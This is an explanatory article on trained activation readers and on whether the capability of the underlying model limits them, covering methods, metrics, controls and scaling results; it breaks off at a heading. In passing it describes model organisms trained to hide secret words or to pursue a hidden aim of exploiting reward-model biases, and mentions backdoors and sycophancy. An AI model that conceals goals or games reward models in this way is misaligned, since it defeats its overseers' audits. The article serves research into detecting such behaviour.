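# Does the capability of the underlying language model limit what a trained activation reader can extract?

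## What activation readers are and where model capability enters

An activation reader is a language model that takes the internal state of another language model as input and describes in words what that state encodes. Researchers build these readers for interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. A language model's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The older tool for examining it is the probe, a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict one property from the numbers, such as the tense of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019. Each new question requires a new probe, whereas a reader can take questions in plain English.

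The reader is itself a language model, so its own knowledge and weaknesses affect its answers. A wrong answer may mean that the internal state didn't contain the answer, that the reader was poorly trained, or that the model it was built from was too weak. The way readers work makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from that last cause.

### Language models and their activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it receives. The running sum is the residual stream, and an activation is the value of that sum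 at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion learned parameters (also called weights), an activation is a list of about 4,000 numbers.

An activation can hold much more than the identity of its token. Attention adds information from the earlier text, and the weights add what the model learned in training. For example, Cywiński and colleagues made 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to play the party game Taboo. They trained each version to hint at one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training text nor the user's prompt. When a user types "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", the model replies without revealing it. But a model that can hint at "moon" presumably represents the moon somewhere in its computation, and a reader has to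 find that representation.

In this example, the Taboo model is the target model, which supplies the activations. Builders make the reader by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, called its underlying model. They usually use a copy of the target, which is called self-reading here. For Taboo, they copy the original Gemma model from before it learned the game, so the reader never learned the secret.

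Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples so that its weights shift towards a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. For each weight matrix, it trains only a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices, and leaves the original weights frozen. Switching the add-ons off restores the original model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses this during training to run the same original weights in two ways, with the add-ons off to produce activations and with them on to read those activations.

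### Question-answering readers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) named the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in natural language. To build their training data, Pan and colleagues prepend an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, to an ordinary user message, and a GPT model writes questions and answers about the instruction. They then run the target model on the combined prompt, insert its activations over the user message into a copy of the target, and fine-tune the copy to give the right answers. This copy is the reader. It isn't given the instruction, so it has to recover it from the instruction's effect on the message activations.

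Karvonen and colleagues call their readers Activation Oracles and train them on a wider mixture of about a million examples. About 64,000 come from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the reader receives activations from a stretch of text and must produce the tokens that came just before or just after it. These last examples need no human labels, so any text corpus can supply more of them.

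To question the Taboo model, an auditor runs it on the user's demand and copies out an activation from halfway up its layers, at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The prompt for the reader then consists of the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation (a plain question mark serves) and the question, "What is the secret word in this text?" The reader processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At that point comes the injection, the step that places the target's activation inside the reader. At each placeholder position i, the reader's vector changes as follows:

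h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the vector that the reader has computed at the placeholder, and vᵢ is the activation from the target. Dividing vᵢ by its length ‖vᵢ‖ leaves a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. Multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ then scales it to the length of hᵢ, so that it neither overwhelms the reader's own state nor becomes negligible next to it. This scaling lets one reader accept vectors of very different sizes, whether they come from different layers or from the difference between two activations. However, the reader never receives the activation's original length, so it can't use any information the target stored there.

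Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector with the injected one. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew 20-fold during training with injection after the first layer, and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. They fixed this growth by adding the injected vector to the placeholder's vector instead.

Given activations from the whole prompt, their reader named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. The reader therefore extracts information that other tools miss, but it still fails on about four attempts in five, and the percentage alone doesn't show why.

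Later work varies this design. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the reader is a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It receives activations from every layer of the target, each at the reader's corresponding layer, so its early layers don't have to interpret activations from the target's late layers. Researchers can also use a reader without having it generate free text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking a reader whether the target believes it is in "evaluation" or in "deployment" and comparing the scores the reader assigns to the two words.

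### Feature describers

A single activation mixes many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rebuilding the activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation h it computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and the function f leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z measures how strongly one dictionary item is present, and the matching column of W_dec is that item's direction in activation space, called an SAE feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B with 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

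Features come without names, so researchers usually name one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. A feature describer works from the feature's direction instead. Li and colleagues took existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, inserted each feature's direction into a reader as if it were a word embedding, and trained the reader to write the label. After tens of thousands of examples, the reader could describe features it had not seen in training. When the reader's vectors differ in length from the target model's, a learned projection maps one model's vectors to the other's.

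In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inject a feature's direction at the layer the feature comes from. Their formula is close to the one for Activation Oracles, with an adjustable strength α and the same direction added at several neighbouring tokens. They freeze every layer up to the injection point and train only those above it, because the lower layers define the space that gives the direction its meaning. Neuronpedia labels vary a good deal in reliability, so they filter them and train on 12,000 to 48,000 of the better ones per SAE.

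An auditor of the Taboo model would run the SAE on the activation, then have the describer put the most active features into words. If "moon" has its own feature and that feature is active, the describer's task is easier than an Activation Oracle's, because the SAE has already separated the concept from the rest of the activation. If the SAE's dictionary has no such feature, the describer never receives the relevant input, and it would fail because of the SAE, however capable its underlying language model is.

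### Natural language autoencoders

Both kinds of training so far need right answers for the reader to imitate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove most of that need with a pair of models. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the activation again. Training pushes both to make the average squared error small:

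L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the pair has a reason to put the activation's content into words, although nobody has told it what the content is.

The verbaliser has the same architecture as the target model. The activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces a token's embedding in the verbaliser's input. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off after the layer the activation comes from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation at that layer is the state of a model that has just read a description, which differs from the state of a model reading the original text. A learned affine map (a matrix plus an offset) corrects for this difference.

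A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads text snippets and writes short accounts of what a language model would be tracking at the point where each snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these accounts from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning follows. In the openly released versions, the verbaliser writes a group of candidate descriptions for each activation and receives a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. The fraction of variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8,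 where 0 equals always predicting the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The method also works with models of modest size. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the baseline pair starts from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and gets 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that their verbalisers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. The false claims usually have the right theme but the wrong details.

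*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested these readers with the Taboo game. Researchers trained each of four models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", then applied verbalisers trained only on the original models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This range is not directly comparable to the Activation Oracle's 21%, because the oracle was asked directly about a secret word and gave one answer per prompt, while the verbaliser was asked no question and described one position after another.

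### Why model size is hard to isolate

In self-reading, comparing readers built from small and large models does not isolate the effect of the reader's capability, because the activations being read change too. A larger underlying model gives the reader more knowledge and a better command of language. But its activations may also encode things that the smaller model never inferred, such as a guess about the user's occupation, and richer activations are harder to describe in full. If accuracy rises, the cause could be a better reader or more informative activations. If accuracy stays the same, the reader could still be better but face a harder task.

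Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders on two of Anthropic's small models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, and on the more capable Opus 4.6. The Opus reader had the lowest reconstruction score throughout training but the best results on four of five tests of whether its descriptions were informative, so the stronger model made a worse reader by one measure and a better one by the other. The training budgets also differed, and the team cautions against treating the three curves as a controlled comparison of scale.

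Meng and colleagues keep more of the setup constant. They train describers from Gemma 3 models of 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and compare them at equal numbers of training examples. But each describer reads features from its own model's SAE, so the directions and their labels also change with model size.

Differences in training can also look like effects of model size. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about 100 invented people and asked readers for those facts when the prompt gave only a name. The readers for three open models reached about 14% accuracy, while the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Haiku may have stored the facts differently, but its reader was also trained differently, with all its weights updated instead of a LoRA add-on, activations taken from a single layer, and the placeholder's vector replaced during injection. The same team found that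 injecting after the first layer instead of the second made no significant difference to training loss on the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3.3-70B, it raised the loss by roughly a tenth and lowered scores on three evaluations by 1 to 11%. Using the earlier injection point for every model would therefore have handicapped only the largest, and might have made size seem to help less than it does.

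### Content, capability and training limits

Three different limits can hold a reader back, and it helps to define them against a fixed set of activations and questions. Let a be the accuracy of a particular trained reader. Let a_U be the best accuracy that any training could achieve with the same underlying model U, and a_max the best that any reader at all could achieve from those activations. The reader's total shortfall then splits into three parts:

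1 − a = (1 − a_max) + (a_max − a_U) + (a_U − a)

The part 1 − a_max comes from the content limit, which is set by what the activations contain. If the Taboo model does not represent "moon" at the token the auditor picked, no reader can find the word there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a likely example in a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known biases in the reward model, which scores answers during training. The output of an autoencoder that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders at two-thirds depth did not, and earlier work with other methods had also found no such features in the later layers.

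The underlying model sets the capability limit, which accounts for a_max − a_U and remains however well the reader is trained. A one-billion-parameter reader would reach this limit if a far stronger target's plan were too intricate for it to follow or express. A model that reads its own activations may also be limited in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it cannot put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor trained into it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the term "AO-verbalizability" for a reader's ability to turn represented information into the intended answer, and distinguishes this from whether the information is present. A failure to verbalise can still result from how the reader was trained.

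The remaining gap, a_U − a, is the training limit, the shortfall that better data, objectives, injection or optimisation would remove with the same underlying model. On Qwen3-8B, an Activation Oracle trained only on the LatentQA data did poorly at Taboo, but improved greatly when the other two kinds of data were added. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) aims for further gains of this kind by using better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, text that the target itself generated, and a stronger injection.

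Nobody can observe a_U or a_max directly. If a probe finds a property that the reader misses, the activations contained that property. An improved recipe that gets better results from the same underlying model shows that the earlier reader had not reached its ceiling. Both results only raise the lower bounds on these quantities. When a reader stops improving, it may have reached its capability limit, or its builders may have run out of ideas. A single result can also be consistent with two limits. Activation Oracles do much worse on activations from the first tenth of the target's layers, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is both because those layers hold less of the relevant information and because the reader was not trained on them.

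The split also depends on every correct answer coming from the activation, and a capable reader can infer some answers itself. In a post on the Activation Oracles work, Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish. A reader with enough knowledge might infer that the user is Irish and report this as the target's belief. The answer would count as correct if the user were Irish. A larger reader would make more such inferences, so its accuracy could rise with size even if it extracted nothing more from the target.

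## Measuring what a reader extracts and excluding what it guesses

Comparing readers across model sizes requires a measure that captures the information they extract. Otherwise, they may all seem to reach the same limit. The comparison also needs control experiments to remove credit for good guesses, which can make a larger model look like a better reader than it is.

### Questions with known answers

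The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the reader answers correctly. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy also depends on how readily the reader answers "yes". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues introduce AObench, a set of tests for these readers. They asked the original Activation Oracle whether the target was being sycophantic, that is, adapting its answer to please the user. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. But oracles built from Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. When the team instead compared the oracle's raw scores (logits) for "Yes" and "No", the difference separated sycophantic responses from the others quite well, with an AUC of 0.83.

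AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A reader that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% on every sycophantic response and 10% on every other response will always answer "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, yet its AUC is 1. If larger models only had a weaker bias toward "No", accuracy would rise with size but AUC would not. AUC only measures ranking, so an auditor judging a single response still needs some labelled cases to decide how high a score counts as a "Yes".

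This habit doesn't explain every poor result. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also measured sycophancy detection by AUC and got only 0.55 to 0.60 with the oracle for Qwen3-32B. They used only ten prompts that hinted at the user's preference and ten that did not. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

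The answer format can matter as much as the threshold. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) played the Taboo game with four oracles and 20 possible secret words. They first let each oracle answer freely, then used forced choice, computing the probability of each of the 20 words and taking the most probable one.

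| Oracle's underlying model | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |

The larger Gemma oracle looks twice as accurate as the smaller one in free text, but is slightly worse with forced choice. Almost all the wrong answers in free text contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote nothing in 14% of cases. Generic words like these take probability away from the right answer, even when the oracle ranks it above the other 19 candidates.

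The table still doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the models come from different generations and each oracle reads a different layer. The choice of layer greatly affects accuracy. When Torrielli and colleagues tried several layers of Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at half depth and 41% at three-quarters depth. A researcher who read every model at half depth would have badly underestimated this one.

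Tests also differ in how easy they are to pass by luck. A chance-adjusted score puts them on one scale. A common form is

adjusted score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the raw score and c is the score from blind guessing. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 on a yes-or-no test and 0.58 on a test with 20 options. AObench reports a chance-adjusted score across its tasks. The adjustment only removes blind guessing, however. A reader that guesses someone's favourite food from their name will beat chance without reading anything from the activations.

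### Open-ended answers

Many useful questions, such as why a model is about to change its answer, have no fixed list of answers, so researchers usually have another language model judge the responses. Bauer and colleagues found such judges noisy and sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and struggled to get one to distinguish good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric.

Vague answers are a particular problem. Jakkli and colleagues collected answers at 77 points in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, and a judge classed 49.4% of the answers as generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any maths problem, so a lenient judge could mark it correct almost every time. Specific answers give the judge more chances to find a mistake, so if larger models write more specific answers, a test that only counts false claims could make them look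 worse.

The judge can also contribute its own knowledge. In the Taboo test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing give the reader's description to a judge, which makes three guesses at the secret word. A better guesser would raise every reader's score, so comparisons across model sizes need to use the same judge.

Even with a good judge, a reader may fail because it receives too little input. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, that is, abandon its current line of reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. With about 20 tokens it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Neither the oracle nor its training had changed, so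 the low score from one token came from the test's limited input.

Readers also tend to produce an answer when they haven't extracted one, and consensus sampling helps identify these cases. In another Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without the filter and 94.3% on the 19.4% of questions that passed it. The filter raised accuracy by discarding answers, not by improving the oracle. Only about 18% of all questions both passed the filter and were answered correctly, so it removed more than half of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. The accuracy of a reader that answers a fifth of the questions isn't comparable to that of one that answers them all, so researchers should compare different model sizes at the same share of questions answered.

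### Descriptions without a question

Feature describers and natural language autoencoders write descriptions without being asked a specific question. For an SAE feature, researchers can test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A language model called the simulator reads the description and predicts the feature's activity on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity â and the real activity a:

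ρ = cov(a, â) / (σₐ σ_â)

A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with it. Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this kind of test cannot distinguish a description of what the feature represents from a description of something that merely occurs alongside it. For example, "formal English" might predict a feature for legal contracts very well if all the formal English in the test set came from contracts. The simulator's ability also affects the score, so the same simulator has to be used when the describer's size changes.

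Autoencoders have a measure that needs no labels at all, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define it as

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The numerator is the reconstruction error that training reduces, and the denominator is the error from always predicting the average activation h̄. An FVE of 0.7 means that reconstructing the activation from the description gives 70% less error than predicting the average.

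A description with a high FVE can still be false because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this distinction. A monitor model used explanations of activations to score a true account against false alternatives. The true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%, against fluent alternatives that changed one, two or four claims about the same activation.

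Training can improve reconstruction while reducing usefulness. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders, scores for naming the technique behind a maths answer and for identifying a book's historical period rose early, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details which help reconstruction may displace details which matter more to an auditor. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

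FVE is especially hard to compare across model sizes in self-reading, because the variance in the denominator changes with the target and the reconstructor usually gets larger too.

### Why a stronger model can score higher without reading more

A reader can answer many questions by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text that the target was processing and then reasoning from it as any language model would. Activation Oracles are heavily trained in text inversion, because most of their training examples ask for nearby tokens. Jakkli and colleagues give the example of a target that mentions modular arithmetic just before it backtracks. If the oracle says the target is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may only be restating those words. In that case, an auditor who can read the text learns nothing new from the answer.

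A more capable underlying model is likely to be better at both steps. It can fill in gaps in an imperfect reconstruction and infer more from the result.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026; not the Li and colleagues who trained feature describers) tested how much of a reader's success the text alone could explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the target and the underlying model, a reader trained on the LatentQA data averaged 64%, as did the ordinary Llama model when given the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the reader averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%.

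To test text inversion directly, they then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and gave its reconstructions to the ordinary Llama model. Averaged over the six kinds of question, Llama again got about 64% right. The trained reader may not work this way, but its score is no evidence that it does more than reconstruct the text and answer from it.

An oracle can also guess the answer from world knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues tried to use oracles to uncover information that Qwen3 models suppress about three topics censored in China: the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the detention of Uyghurs. But the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it contains the same facts. It detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary Qwen3 given the conversation also detected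 it in five of nine. Nine attempts are too few to rank the three methods, but they show that the oracle could give the right answer without activations.

Fine-tuning seems to have worsened the problem by making the oracle more likely to discuss these topics than the model it came from. The abstract of the workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominated here. A larger model would usually have even more knowledge of such topics.

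### PersonaQA

A stronger test uses facts that the reader could not already have learned. For this, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned target models on these texts, then gave readers only the targets' activations and asked about the people.

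The dataset has three versions. In the original, each person's attributes fit common associations with their name, so a reader can often guess the country. PersonaQA-Shuffled breaks these associations by shuffling the attributes among people. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both names and attributes are made up, so even the possible answers are new to the reader.

Li and colleagues compared the trained reader with a text-only model and with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a model without training it to read activations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged here over the six attributes:

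| Version | Text-only model | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original version, the trained reader seems to extract a good deal, including the right country 72% of the time. Its success almost disappears when shuffling the facts removes the associations between names and attributes. When it read targets that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly reporting what someone with that name would probably like.

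Some differences in the table come from the scoring. Patchscopes produces one output for each layer of the reader and counts as correct if any of them contains the answer, which gives it many chances to name a common sport or board game. The scoring puts the text-only model at a disadvantage, because that model tends to write long answers and only the first 20 tokens count.

Next, Li and colleagues taught the reader facts about an enlarged set of fantasy people before training it to read activations. It then scored between 15% and 33% on the six attributes. To check whether these answers came from the activations, they also gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned the fantasy facts. The reader still scored between 12% and 45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a reader that had learned the list could get 10% or more by guessing, but guessing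 doesn't easily explain the 45% on favourite foods. The reader apparently recognised the names and answered from the facts it had been taught.

The zeros on the fantasy version don't establish a capability limit. The targets had learned the facts, but the reader had been trained only on LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues later used more varied training and recovered some facts that models had learned through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used only models of about eight billion parameters and left the effect of size to future work. Their design could still help test that effect, because a larger reader that improves on the original version but not on the shuffled one has become better at guessing.

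### Controls to run at every size

The most important control is a text-only model that starts from the same underlying model as the reader. It gets the same questions, but it receives the target's input text instead of the target's activations. Ideally it also gets comparable fine-tuning, so that it learns to answer in the same style.

Researchers have to repeat this control for each model. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B for hidden knowledge by asking it to infer a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Across 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen3-8B was almost always more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions than when it read the text. This suggests that its activations held knowledge it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a test that rules out guessing from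 text by an eight-billion-parameter model may not do so for a much larger one.

The same problem affects a test by Jakkli and colleagues in which an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. The oracle for Qwen3-32B repeatedly output "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. Text inversion did little to help this oracle, but a stronger one might reconstruct the problem and calculate the answer itself.

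A text-only control can also exclude information that the reader does extract from activations. In self-reading, the text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the same text. Bauer and colleagues trained such a control and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, although they were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. A tie would mean that the oracle adds little for an auditor who already has the text, but the oracle could still be using its activations. Subtracting the text-only score therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much a reader extracts.

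Running the trained reader with no activations is an easier check. It catches knowledge that fine-tuning has made easier to express, as with the censored topics, and an untrained text-only model would miss that knowledge. In the Taboo test by Torrielli and colleagues, the reader's input without activations is identical for all 20 words, so the reader could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles scored higher than that when given activations.

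Researchers can also give the reader activations from another prompt or target and score its answer against the original question. A reader that uses its input should then fail. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this idea to models that hide secret words, counting how often each word appears in descriptions of models that hide a different one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions. Much of the apparent success on the model that was hiding "book" could therefore come from a general tendency to mention books.

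The swap is more informative when the text stays the same, because text inversion then gives the same answer each time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* ran one prompt through three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, and got three different answers, so the verbaliser must have used something other than the prompt.

Jakkli and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they changed the earlier context but kept the tested tokens identical. They gave Qwen3-32B logic puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and took activations from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It may have failed to read the activations, or activations over such neutral phrases may contain no trace of the missing fact. A probe on the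 same activations would help distinguish these explanations.

They also edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it backtracked for a different reason, again keeping the tested tokens the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. So the oracle was responding to the activations it was given, but perhaps only to the traces of nearby text in them.

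Facts that exist only in the target's weights, as in Taboo and PersonaQA-Shuffled, protect best against guessing. Researchers need to check that targets of every size have learned the facts equally well, or a difference between targets will look like a difference between readers. Success on these tests also may not fully carry over to ordinary models. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a faint artificial push towards pirate themes before it showed in the target's text. They suspect that fine-tuning a model to have a secret may shift its activations in a similar way, which would make the secret unusually easy to find.

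Separating description from question answering would remove another source of confusion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a reader that describes what it finds without seeing the question, and a second model that answers from that description. A researcher could then vary the reader's size while keeping the answering model fixed. The reader could still add guesses, but they would be visible in its description.

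### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a small reader and a large reader answer the same questions, and a text-only model of each size answers them too. All the figures here are invented.

| | Small model | Large model | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with activations | 52% | 70% | 18 points |
| Text-only model | 45% | 59% | 14 points |
| Advantage of the reader | 7 points | 11 points | 4 points |

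The raw scores suggest that size helps a great deal. But most of the improvement also appears without activations. If r is the accuracy of a reader and t that of the text-only model, the gain left over is

(r_large − r_small) − (t_large − t_small) = 18 − 14 = 4 points

With 500 questions, the remaining four-point gain could easily be noise. If the errors in the four accuracies were independent, its standard error would be about 4.4 points, compared with about 1.4 points for 5,000 questions. Because all four models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can reduce the standard error further.

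Subtraction also ignores how much room each reader had to improve. The small text-only model did not answer 55% of the questions correctly, and its reader's 7-point advantage is 13% of that. The large text-only model did not answer 41% correctly, and its reader's 11-point advantage is 27% of that. On this scale, the large reader looks twice as good as the small one. Neither calculation is clearly right, because the two text-only models fail on different questions. Comparing the readers on the questions that both text-only models got wrong would be better, although in self-reading any remaining gain could still come from richer activations.

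## Accuracy across model sizes when reader and target grow together

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that readers built from larger models did not always find more secret words, and calls this surprising. Readers are fine-tuned language models, so it is natural to expect them to improve as language models do. Meng and colleagues suggest that differences in model capacity could explain why their larger feature describers are more accurate.

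*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) provides some support for this expectation in models not trained as readers. Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best, but even they failed most of the time, and the other models showed no simple trend. Training changes these results so much that we can infer little from them about where a trained reader would stop improving.

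Most published comparisons of trained readers use self-reading, so the target grows along with the reader. They can still show whether accuracy stops improving beyond a certain model size.

### Feature describers at 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, training describers from Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. They chose four layers in each model, at roughly a quarter, half, two-thirds and 85% of its depth, and trained a separate describer for each layer on 12,000 pairs of features and labels. Every describer used the same prompt and injection strength.

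The score is the percentage of features for which the describer's answer agrees with the Neuronpedia label. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged agreement for all three sizes. It accepted synonyms, strongly overlapping concepts, and broader, narrower or directly associated concepts, so an imprecise answer can count as a match.

Each describer took three tests on features it had not seen in training:

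- The standard test has 1,000 features from across the SAE's dictionary. Their labels meet the same quality bar as the training data. The Qwen3 model had to give at least 4 out of 5 both to the label's specificity and to the consistency of the texts that activate the feature, and the label had to fit at least 87.5% of those texts.
- The strict test has another 1,000 features, which scored 5 out of 5 on both ratings.
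- The low-index test has 200 features that also meet the strict bar but come from the start of the dictionary. The SAEs for Gemma 3 have a nested design whose training gives priority to these early features when rebuilding an activation.

These are the scores on the standard test after training on 12,000 pairs:

| Depth of the layer | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 19.6% | 32.9% | 48.1% |
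| Half | 18.7% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
| Two-thirds | 8.9% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
| 85% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

Accuracy rises with model size at every layer, including on the strict and low-index tests. On the low-index features, the largest describer did best at a quarter of its depth, where it matched 80.5% of the labels, compared with 51.5% for the 4B describer and 33.0% for the 1B one.

The layer matters about as much as the model's size. The 27B describer at 85% depth scores below the 4B describer at a quarter depth. Meng and colleagues think this may be because a describer has less computation left to interpret a direction that enters at a late layer. They also train only the layers above the injection point. In the 1B model, that leaves 18 layers at a quarter depth but only 3 at 85%. In the 27B model, it leaves 45 and 8. A larger model therefore gives the describer more processing steps as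 well as wider layers. However, each layer has its own SAE, so features from late layers may themselves be harder to describe.

More training data helped the larger models but not the smallest. At three of the four layers, the team had enough good labels to double the training set to 24,000 pairs for all three sizes. Averaged over those layers, doubling the data changed the standard score by −0.5 points for the 1B model, +3.3 points for the 4B model and +3.9 points for the 27B model. This would happen if the 1B describer had reached its capability limit, but a poorly chosen learning rate could also cause it, and the team did not report trying several for each size.

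A larger model can also make up for a lack of data. The 27B describer trained on 1,500 pairs scored 36.4% at a quarter depth, higher than the 4B describer trained on eight times as many.

### Do the gains slow down?

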